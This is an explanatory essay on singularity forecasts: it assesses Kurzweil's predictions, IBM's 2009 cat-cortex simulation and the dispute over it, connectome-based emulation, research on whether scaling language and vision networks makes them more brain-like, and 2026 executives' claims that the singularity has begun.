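Kurzweil's economic forecasts did badly. The figures here come from his 2001 essay because his 2005 book only repeated World Bank growth forecasts, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026). In the essay, Kurzweil claimed that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year and that its underlying growth rate would double about every decade. He expected recessions to be shallow and short. He also argued that share prices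 should triple once investors stopped thinking linearly, and he expected investors to make that change over the next several years.

FAI found that from 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. A rate of 3.5 percent that doubled every decade would have reached nearly 20 percent by 2026, and 20 percent is the rate at which Nordhaus would declare a singularity. The recession that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the Great Depression. The S&P 500, the main index of American shares, did triple, but not until 2021.

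In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil concedes that measured productivity growth "has actually slowed since the internet revolution in the 1990s". He argues that this is because output statistics leave out the value of free digital products. For example, about 186 million American adults spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020. At the minimum wage, that time would be worth $287 billion a year. He puts the value of all social media at over $1 trillion.

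The statistics do miss something here. American output in 2020 was about $21 trillion, so Facebook would add 1.4 percent to it and all social media about 5 percent. Spread over the fifteen years or so in which social media developed, 5 percent raises annual growth by about a third of a percentage point, which is far less than the forecast's error. The calculation also treats every minute on Facebook as a gain, though people would otherwise have spent many of those minutes watching television or with friends. If the acceleration happens mostly where nobody can measure it, growth figures can't be evidence for or against it.

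### The date for human-level AI

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has held up best. He has said repeatedly that by then AI will "do everything that any human being can do", as *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him. In 2005 he expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet him $10,000 that no computer would pass the test before 2030, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

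With three years to go, whether Kurzweil's 2029 prediction looks right depends on which version of it one takes. Chatbots already pass for people in short conversations. For intellectual work, 2029 now looks like a sensible central guess and may be late. In January 2026, FAI cited forecasts of 2031 for fully automated AI coders and 2033 for a strong form of general AI, but by November the AI Futures Project expected AI that could replace the best human researchers in the field to arrive in 2027. The version that covers "everything" is much harder to meet. Kurzweil's 2001 list of human abilities included moving physically through the world, and robots that can nurse a patient or rewire an old house by 2029 seem unlikely.

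Even so, he deserves a lot of credit for a date that many people scorned in 2005, though rather less for his reasoning. Computing per dollar fell well short of his curve, and brain scans contributed little to the software. But he was broadly right that enormous growth in computing, including growth in spending, would make machines intelligent within a few decades.

None of this gives much support to the 2045 date. Kurzweil argued that a machine that reaches human level will "necessarily soar past it", because computers can copy a skill in seconds and run far faster than neurons. If those advantages set off the loop that Good described, sixteen years after 2029 is probably too long to wait. If bottlenecks hold the loop back, the merger still requires devices that can safely connect a living brain to a computer at millions of points, and we can't predict from trends in the price of computing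 when surgeons or patients will have them.

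## IBM's 2009 cortex simulation: a brain-sized model on a supercomputer

Kurzweil expected engineers to learn from brain scans how to program a computer as powerful as a brain. In November 2009, IBM researchers announced a model on the scale of a cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. They had simulated more than a billion simplified neurons on a supercomputer, connecting them according to averages measured by anatomists rather than the wiring of any particular cat. This is probably the closest anyone in AI has come to claiming that scale alone makes a machine brain-like, though the researchers claimed much less than the headlines did.

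### What IBM built

*The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes two simulations. The larger had 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The team estimated that a cat's cortex has just under a billion neurons and a little over six trillion synapses, so the model was bigger on both counts. It ran on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory.

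A real neuron has a tree of branching fibres, and its voltage differs from one branch to another. IBM's neurons had a single compartment, which means one voltage for the whole cell. The simplest "point neuron" of this kind follows the equation

$\tau\, dV/dt = -(V - V_0) + RI$

Here V is the voltage, V₀ its resting level, I the incoming current, R the cell's resistance and τ the time over which the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops back. Where a signal arrives on the cell makes no difference in such a model, but it often does in a real neuron.

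IBM's version was somewhat more detailed. Modha (2009), who led the project, wrote in a Q&A on his website that the neurons adapted their firing rates and that the synapses could strengthen or weaken, as they do in learning. The wiring followed a statistical map of cat cortex, so the model had roughly the right number of connections between cell types, but individual cells were connected at random.

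The cat model was the fourth in a series, and a much larger one followed in 2012.

| Model | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Memory | Bytes per synapse | Times slower than real time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% of a mouse cortex | December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 1 TB | 20 | 10 |
| Rat cortex | April 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 8 TB | 18 | 10 |
| 1% of a human cortex | March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32 TB | 16 | 100–1,000 |
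| Cat cortex | November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 144 TB | 16 | 100–1,000 |
| Human synapse count | November 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,500 TB | 11 | 1,542 |

The computer's memory determined which animal's cortex the simulation could match in size. At 16 bytes per synapse, 144 terabytes hold about nine trillion synapses, and Modha told TechNewsWorld that cat scale was the best his team could do with the supercomputer available.

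The last row also shows how loose the term "brain-sized" is. The model in *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) has about six times as many neurons as a human brain, but its synapse count is within the range estimated for one human brain, 60 to 240 trillion. Each neuron has only about 260 synapses, compared with nearly 5,500 in the cat model. The researchers were testing a design for a computer chip, and wrote that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain. It took around 13 minutes to simulate half a second of activity.

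### From the paper to the headlines

IBM (2009) announced the cat model in a press release as the first "near real-time" simulation of its size. Vu (2009), writing for IBM's partner, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used the same phrase in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*. But the reported figures are all much slower than real time. The paper gives a slowdown of 643 times when the average neuron fires once a second, so one second of brain activity took almost eleven minutes. Modha's own page gives the slowdown as 100 to 1,000 times in one place and 83 times in another.

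The release also reported significant progress towards a computer with the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action, interaction and cognition, though the model had none of these abilities. Modha acknowledged on his website that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat" and that neuroscience had no recipe for wiring up a thinking system. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain.

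The correction did not spread widely. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) reported that IBM had replicated the cortex of an average house cat, and VentureBeat (2009) wrote that the computer's intelligence approached "the smarts of a cat". The headline of Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) added "All of the Cat Brain". But the model covered the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station beneath it, and left out the cerebellum, the spinal cord and much else.

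### Markram's objection

Five days after the announcement, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, sent a furious letter to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to reporters. Markram led Blue Brain, a rival project that was simulating a small piece of rat cortex in great detail. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes the words "scam", "hoax" and "PR stunt".

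The technical complaint was that point neurons leave out nearly everything in a real neuron. They have no branches and no detailed ion channels (the molecular gates that produce a neuron's electrical signals), and Markram called their synapses "totally trivial", according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). He argued that connecting a billion of them produces a large artificial neural network less complex than an ant's brain, and wrote that no qualified neuroscientist would call it close to a cat's.

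He was right about the cat, but his claim that most existing simulators could have done the same thing on a big enough machine was weaker. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a competing project, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other simulators could handle 147,000 processors, and was impressed that IBM had divided the work among them almost perfectly evenly. The paper won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing, and it should be judged mainly as that kind of achievement.

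Modha's team also defended its simulation on scientific grounds, arguing that because neurons communicate by spikes, a model that reproduced every spike in a brain would capture what the brain computes, whatever else it left out. It is hard to show that a model comes close to this. IBM's evidence was that activity spread through the layers of the simulated cortex in a pattern similar to the one seen in animals, and that the network alternated between active and quiet periods as a sleeping brain does. Modha's and Markram's simulations had no senses or muscles, and in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski judged that both resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than the behaviour of a cat.

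### Three neurons, wired in two ways

Even perfectly simulated neurons would not have been enough, because a network's behavior also depends on which cells connect to which. Both networks in the table have three identical neurons, A, B and C, and three connections. Each neuron fires if any neuron connected to it fired a moment earlier. In each network, someone makes A fire once and then leaves the network alone.

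| Step | A→B, B→C, C→A | A→B, A→C, B→C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A fires | A fires |
| 1 | B fires | B and C fire |
| 2 | C fires | C fires |
| 3 | A fires | nothing |
| 4 | B fires | nothing |

The pulse keeps going round the first network forever, which gives that network a simple memory, but in the second it has died out by step 3. In both, the average neuron has one incoming and one outgoing connection, so a builder who knew only the averages could not tell which network to make. The kind of connection matters too. If the connection from C to A in the first network stopped A from firing instead of making it fire, the pulse would die out there by step 3 too.

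IBM had averages of this kind for the cat, in far more detail. Markram, whose letter concentrated on the cells, had them too. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung made the point about wiring in a book excerpted in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Blue Brain's neurons were much more realistic than IBM's, each with hundreds of electrical compartments, but nobody had mapped the connections of a piece of cortex. Markram therefore assumed that wherever two neurons' fibres touched, a synapse formed with some fixed probability. Researchers had already found exceptions to that rule.

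Seung's other criticism was that Markram had no clear test of success either. Anyone can simulate a lot of equations and say the result is like a brain.

### Markram's ten years

Markram had told an audience in 2009 that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". Modha's forecast for the same year, 2019, was more modest: a human-scale simulation might then run in close to real time. He got there by scaling up the hardware. The cat model was about 4.5 percent the size of a human cortex and ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine doing half a petaflop, or 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A full-sized model in real time would need

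$0.5 \times \dfrac{1}{0.045} \times 83 \approx 920$ petaflops,

which is close to the exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) in his forecast. The first supercomputer to pass an exaflop on the standard test, Frontier, did so in 2022. As a hardware forecast, that is a miss by only three years.

Markram's promise fared worse. In 2015 he and his colleagues published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many, so after six of the ten years the model would still have had to double in size more than 21 times to match it. A later study, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, extends the method to a larger region of a young rat's cortex, but its connections are still predicted from anatomy rather than copied from one rat's wiring.

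By then Markram's ambition had grown into the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a budget of €1 billion, according to Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*. It aimed to understand the human brain by modelling it in a computer. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking its aims and management, and the following year its board dissolved the small executive committee that included Markram. The project ended in September 2023 after spending around €600 million, without having simulated a human brain.

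The Human Brain Project did produce other things. Its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts more than 3,000 publications from 155 institutions, and the European Commission credits the project with medical advances, including a technology from Amsterdam that restores some sight to blind people. The outside reviewers cited in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* praised its brain atlases and simulation software. These are respectable results, and it would be unfair to call the whole project a hoax. But Markram had asked whether IBM's model resembled the brain it was named after, and his own project also failed that test. Its simulated cells were better than Modha's, but their wiring was just as uncertain and the simulation produced no behaviour.

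### Copying a brain instead

Whole brain emulation starts instead with a connectome, a map of one particular brain's neurons and synapses. The map alone is not enough. Biologists have long had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, but when Seung wrote, nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system. Researchers lacked good models of the worm's neurons, and the map did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit, the distinction that silenced the ring of three.

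In 2009 IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Fifteen years later, researchers could simulate an important part of that reaction. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has almost 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map into a simulation, treating each cell as a point neuron and estimating whether it excites or inhibits others. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the cells that living flies use to start feeding.

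The neurons in Shiu's model were at least as crude as the ones Markram had ridiculed, and there were less than a ten-thousandth as many as in IBM's. Yet the model made a testable prediction about an animal's behaviour. For this purpose, real wiring mattered more than size or detailed cells, although a fly's feeding reflex is an easy case and the same may not hold for a mammal's memory.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Engineers had designed the connection, including the controllers that turned a few signals from the brain into leg movements, so much of the walking skill came from their work. The model also does not learn as a living fly does, and one map records a brain at a single moment.

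Mammals are much further off. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger, and a human brain about a million times larger. Meanwhile, researchers kept scaling up simulations, now with more realistic neurons. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons, each made of many compartments. Its wiring combines data from many animals, so it models mouse cortex in general rather than any one mouse's. It has far fewer neurons than IBM's model had sixteen years earlier, because realistic neurons take much more computation to simulate.

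Whether a large enough simulation would be conscious is a separate dispute. Markram thought it would be. He told IEEE Spectrum that consciousness exists because of the way brains are wired, and he hoped Blue Brain would one day talk back to him. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a member of IBM's own project team, defends a theory that implies it would not be. He holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another, and the circuits of an ordinary computer do not act on one another as neurons do, even when they run a perfect simulation of a brain. Such a simulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, so asking it would not resolve the dispute.

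None of these projects involved a claim about economic growth. Emulations matter to Hanson's forecast because they could do people's jobs and be copied cheaply. IBM's model could not do any job, and it took an entire supercomputer eleven minutes to simulate one second of activity.

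## Large neural networks: whether scale makes them more like a brain

IBM's simulation followed the anatomy of a cat's cortex as closely as its builders could manage, but it reproduced none of a cat's behavior. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can do a great deal even though their design includes hardly any brain anatomy. For years their builders improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Some advocates of this approach expected the networks to become more like brains internally as they grew, and researchers have since tested that expectation.

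### The scaling hypothesis

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computing have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. A chess program that relied on massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997. Researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game were dismayed and objected that people did not play by brute force. General methods also won in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

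Sutton's lesson is about which methods work, and he advises against imitating the mind. Researchers kept building systems that worked as they thought their own minds worked, which he called "a colossal waste of researcher's time". He wanted them to build in only search and learning, and let the machine discover the rest.

The essayist Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That language model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that keeps working at larger sizes, increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge if they simply train ever larger networks on ever more varied data. He contrasted this with a weak hypothesis, which he attributed to the AI company DeepMind. On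 that view, researchers must first find the right algorithms, in effect replicating a mammal's brain module by module, and can then scale up each module.

Engineers build in the resemblance to a brain under the weak hypothesis, though Branwen thought some of it would appear under the strong one without being designed. He wrote that as models and datasets grow, networks pass from superficial correlations to "more human-like brain activity", and cited a 2020 study led by the neuroscientist Martin Schrimpf. His essay therefore claims both that larger networks become more capable and that they become more like a brain. The first claim has held up very well since 2020. Schrimpf later co-wrote two of the most careful tests of the second.

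### What a scaling law measures

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its error on each token, called the loss, is

$\text{loss} = -\ln p$

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 0.1, the loss is 2.3. A scaling law describes how the average loss falls as developers use more computing power, more parameters or more data. For GPT-3 and smaller models of the same design, the law for computing power was

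$L = 2.57\, C^{-0.048}$

with C in petaflop/s-days, the work that a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second gets through in a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, so its loss should be 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, or 1.73. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18 percent, averaged geometrically. With a thousand times as much computing the loss would be 1.24 and the probability 29 percent. To halve the loss, the computing would have to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.048), which is almost two million.

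Scaling laws forecast a model's loss well but its abilities only loosely, and small changes in loss can matter a lot. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he gave GPT-2's figure in bits and GPT-3's in natural units. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. That was enough for GPT-3 to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen did not know of anyone who had predicted this ability from the scaling curve.

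Scaling laws forecast a network's loss, not its resemblance to a brain. Branwen's own account of how networks learn arithmetic shows why the two are different. A network can memorise thousands of sums as a table, or it can learn a procedure for adding. Both kinds of network give the same answers and have the same loss on the memorised sums, although they work completely differently inside. Tests of ability have the same limitation because they score only the answers.

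Language models already predict the next word better than people do, so lowering their loss further can make them less like human readers. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, compared models' loss on each word of a set of stories with the time 180 people took to read that word. People slow down at words they find hard, and early in training the models' losses rose at the same words. As the models became better predictors than people, the match with reading times got worse.

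### How researchers measure brain alignment

To compare the inside of a network with the inside of a brain, researchers need recordings of both. The usual procedure for language has five steps:

1. People read or listen to sentences while a scanner, or electrodes on the brain, record activity at many sites. The researchers feed the same sentences to the network and record the activity of its units.
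2. They set some of the sentences aside for testing.
3. On the remaining sentences they fit, for each site in the brain, the weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts the recording. The fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights so that the sum does not simply follow the noise.
4. They apply the same weights to the sentences they set aside, and calculate the correlation r between predicted and recorded activity.
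5. They divide r by a noise ceiling c, which estimates how well other people's brain activity predicts this person's.

The score is r/c. A score of 1 means that the network predicts a person's brain activity as well as other people's brains do, but this can be a low standard. For one set of brain scans that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, c was only 0.086, so a network could score 1 while accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation in the recordings. For their cleanest scans, c was 0.559.

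The weighted sum also makes the test insensitive to how a network arranges its information. Suppose network A has two units with activities x and y, and network B has two units with activities x + y and x − y. If a brain site's activity is 3x + y, it equals 3 times A's first unit plus A's second, and also 2 times B's first unit plus B's second. Both networks predict it perfectly, although no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other. Brain alignment therefore mostly measures whether a network contains the information that drives a brain area, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

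### Vision: the neural match levels off

Many studies of scale compared models that differed in many ways at once, so they could not isolate the effect of size. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks from scratch to classify images. They varied the number of parameters within several families of design, and the number of training images from one per category to the full dataset. They compared the networks with recordings from four areas of the primate visual system: V1, where the cortex first processes the image, V2, V4, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which helps to recognise objects. In a separate behavioural test, they checked whether the networks confused the same objects as primates did.

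With C for the number of operations used in training, divided by 10¹³, the best-fitting curves were

$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$

where 1 is the highest possible score. The table gives the values of both formulas.

| Training operations | Match with behaviour | Match with neural activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
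| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The behavioural score keeps climbing, while the neural score has little left to gain by 10¹⁹ operations and can never pass 0.48. The lower rows are extrapolations, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. Since 0.48 is less than half of the maximum, the test's upper limit does not explain the plateau. Feather and colleagues' figure of about 90 percent for IT is measured against an easier standard, the agreement between one animal and another.

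Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling current designs might be enough to match human behaviour in recognising objects. The formula supports this in the limit, but a behavioural score of even 0.9 would take roughly 10³² operations, a billion times the figure in the bottom row of the table.

Scale raised alignment most for behaviour, then for IT, V4, V2 and V1 in that order, so the visual areas that process more complex features gained more. With ten times the computing power, the best way to raise alignment was to use about five times as many training images and only twice as many parameters. The kind of image also mattered, since training on handwritten digits had hardly any effect.

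Networks of different designs all converged on similar scores. Some designs, such as convolutional networks, apply the same small filters across the whole image, and these matched the recordings fairly well before any training. Others began lower and needed more data. Training networks without labels did not remove the plateau either.

Small networks can therefore predict brain recordings very well. AlexNet, a 2012 design, is tiny by today's standards. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that a version trained to resist images altered to fool it ranks third of 450 models at predicting one set of V2 recordings on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that compares models with brain data.

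*Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It studies decoding, which works in the opposite direction, from brain signals to the picture a person saw. Larger networks were not reliably better when researchers matched the signals to a network's final layer, but decoding improved consistently with size when they used the best intermediate layer. A study can therefore miss an effect of scale by looking in the wrong layer. But this does little to explain the plateau in Gokce and Schrimpf's results, because they had already chosen the layer for each brain area by how well it fitted. Larger networks may also improve decoding by representing pictures better, without being any more like the brain.

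### Language: an early plateau

Early results for language favoured the scaling hypothesis. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 language models with brain scans and found that similarity rose with model size, the amount of training data, and scores on tests of ability. But the models came from different developers, with different data and training methods, and larger models have more units.

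The number of units matters because a weighted sum with more terms has more ways to fit the recordings. The penalty on large weights and the held-out test reduce this advantage but do not eliminate it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, cites one study reporting that scaling increases alignment and another reporting that larger models predict brain scans less well once researchers control for the extra dimensions.

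AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, dealt with both problems. They used eight models from the Pythia series, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. They took the same number of units from each model, choosing those that responded more to sentences than to a control such as lists of non-words. Neuroscientists use the same kind of comparison to find the brain's language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The researchers tested every model at 34 points in its training against five sets of brain recordings.

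With the number of units fixed, larger models had no advantage, and average alignment fell between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. During training, alignment stayed near its starting level for the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply to a peak at around 8 billion tokens. That was less than 3 percent of the way through the 300 billion training tokens, and alignment was flat for the rest.

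A model from another series, SmolLM2, shows how long the plateau lasts. Its average alignment was 0.50 after 250 billion tokens and 0.54 after 4 trillion, and it ranged from 0.47 to 0.53 in between. Training on sixteen times as much text raised alignment, at most, by about the size of these fluctuations.

AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the plateau to the kind of skill the models were acquiring. Alignment rose with knowledge of grammar, which models acquire early. World knowledge and reasoning kept improving long afterwards, but alignment did not. This fits what neurologists see in people with damage confined to the language network, who lose language but can still do mathematics and reason about other people's thoughts.

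That explanation also limits what the result can show. If reasoning happens elsewhere in the brain, a model that gets better at reasoning might be growing more like those other regions, and a test confined to the language network would miss it. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect a similar effect in the regions used for logical reasoning. Nobody can check this with the public recordings, because the sentences used in them do not reliably engage those regions.

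The 2026 results mostly agree with the plateau but put it at a larger size. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used scans of nine people listening to stories to compare models of up to 14 billion parameters from three series. In the Qwen2.5 series, the models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters scored the same, and both beat the 1.5-billion model by 0.07. The 7-billion model scored slightly lower than the 3-billion one, though the paper reports that difference as significant in its text but not in its table. Oota and colleagues did not hold the number of units constant. This may explain part of the smallest models' shortfall, but it makes the equal scores of the 3-billion and 14-billion models more convincing, because the larger model had more units and still scored no higher.

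They also damaged the models on purpose. Deleting the smallest half of the weights in the 3-billion-parameter model lowered its alignment only from 0.924 to 0.907, a drop smaller than the margin of error. Some compression methods worsened a model's grammar and its grasp of longer passages but hardly changed its alignment. Conversely, models with about 1 billion parameters kept much of their skill on the language tests but matched the brain markedly less well.

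*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), by contrast, reports that language models deliberately made worse at predicting brain activity also became worse at language, and concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. It seems safer to conclude only that some of the information that drives the brain's language network, such as what a word means or how a sentence fits together, is probably information that any competent language user needs, so removing it harms performance. This is compatible with a plateau, since a model could need that information without becoming any more brain-like after acquiring it.

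Trends within a study are more informative than absolute scores, which are not comparable between studies. Oota and colleagues' best models score above 0.9 and SmolLM2 about 0.5, partly because the researchers used different recordings and calculated the ceiling differently. Scores also vary widely within a single study. At 4 trillion tokens, SmolLM2 scored 1.05 on one set of recordings and 0.05 on another.

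### What a high score can hide

In a 2024 paper, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues argued against relying too heavily on these scores. One problem is how researchers choose the test sentences. In a well-known set of brain scans, people read short passages on 24 topics, one sentence at a time. If researchers pick test sentences at random, most of them have neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain scans change slowly, and sentences on one topic share words, so a network can score well by recognising the passage. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics for testing instead, the scores of trained models fell by half.

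Another problem is that untrained networks, which have random parameters and so no knowledge of any language, still reached about half the score of trained ones on the harder test. AlKhamissi and colleagues traced this to simple properties of the design. Networks that combined information from all the words so far did better than networks that used only the last one, and even a plain average over the words did fairly well. Marking each word's position also helped. A good part of a typical score may therefore reflect the reader's position in the sentence and roughly which words have already appeared.

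Some alignment remains after these corrections. Trained models still score about twice as high as untrained ones when whole topics are held out, and scores drop when researchers feed the models random tokens in place of the sentences people read. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) also describes an experiment in which Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to produce sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the brain's language network, and the sentences had those effects in people. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation in old data. It establishes that the model tracks features the brain responds to, but not that the model and the brain compute those features in the same way. The same paper cites Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth, who attribute alignment to shared features alone.

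*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision models that predict brain activity also resemble the brain in other ways. It compared 47 models with scans of ten people watching short videos. By the usual score, models with very different designs, training data and goals did equally well, and the best predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. The study then applied a stricter test. Each visual area in a real brain has a characteristic profile of similarity to all the other areas, and these profiles are nearly the same from one person to the next. A model layer that truly resembled an area should reproduce its profile, but even top-ranked models often failed to.

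This means that high scores exaggerate how brain-like current models are, and that a plateau in the usual score might hide a change, in either direction, that a stricter test would reveal. The researchers who varied size directly also used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose internal activity outsiders cannot record. On the evidence so far, more scale improves the match from poor to moderate, but the improvement stops early and shows no sign of starting again.

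### Brute force or better methods

Developers have found better designs and training methods, which get more out of the same number of operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and it may account for much of the improvement in recent models that was attributed above to their growth.

GPT-3's scaling law gives an idea of how far growth alone would go. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. Under the law, training a larger model of the same design with 10²⁶ operations, roughly 320 times as many, would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.31, a fall of a quarter, the same as between GPT-2 and GPT-3. A second step of that size would take another 320 times as much computing, or about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into skill, so it is unclear how many such steps separate GPT-3 from the models of 2026, but each one is very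 expensive.

Better methods can replace much of that computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need only about a sixth of the computing to get the same result a year later. At that rate, better algorithms alone would match a thousandfold increase in computing in just under four years.

The timing of recent progress also fits this. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the organisation's index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincides with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produced reasoning models. That is a change of method, whereas scaling in the strict sense keeps the method the same.

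Still, the case for computing power is strong. Researchers need it to find better methods, since they must try many ideas that fail. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, for practice instead of for training on more text, and it works because that power is available. Sutton would say this illustrates his lesson that the methods that succeed are the ones that can use more computation. Branwen also expected efficiency to come second, since it is easier to make something efficient after it exists. A laboratory that tried to reach today's abilities on 2012 hardware would very likely have failed to discover the methods, let alone run them.

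Recent progress came from combining more computing power with better methods, which multiplied each other's effects, so "brute force" describes it badly. The methods seem to account for much of the speed-up since 2024. The strong scaling hypothesis was right that no one would need to rebuild the brain piece by piece, but simply enlarging GPT-3 probably wouldn't have brought this much progress so soon.

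### If ability grows and resemblance does not

METR's time horizons are still growing quickly, but the match between models and the brain's language network stops improving at a model size that can still run on a good laptop. If both trends continue, models could take over expert work without becoming more like a brain.

The economic claim does not depend on whether large neural networks resemble brains. Hanson's and Nordhaus's models depend on the price of machines and how easily they can replace people. A firm deciding whether to give its accounts to a neural network would compare the cost and the number of mistakes, and would not need to know whether the network's middle layers predict activity in the temporal lobe. Good's loop does not require a brain-like design either.

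If scaling turned networks into brains, one could expect them to acquire everything brains can do, including skills they have shown no trace of yet. Without that premise, success at programming is weak evidence that they will succeed at nursing or plumbing, and forecasters have to look at each kind of work separately. Sceptics may be right that a network is nothing like a brain, but they cannot infer from this that it will never do the work that brains do.

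## The 2026 statements that the singularity has begun

Between January and September 2026, four heads of technology companies said that the singularity had begun or was close, or that general AI had arrived. They were Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They meant different things, and some of their statements are ambiguous.

### Hassabis: the foothills

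Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by telling the audience that they were at "the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) interviewed him a few hours later for *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, and reports that he had debated the line with colleagues beforehand. In the interview, Hassabis said the singularity "means the era that we're in".

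He put it differently at Stanford the same week. In the transcript published by McDowell (2026), he describes the singularity as the era surrounding the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects in 2030, give or take a year. He thinks people will look back in ten years and see 2026 as the foothills. This version suits the metaphor better, because it places the singularity in the future. He was speaking up now because AI agents had begun to be useful in people's work.

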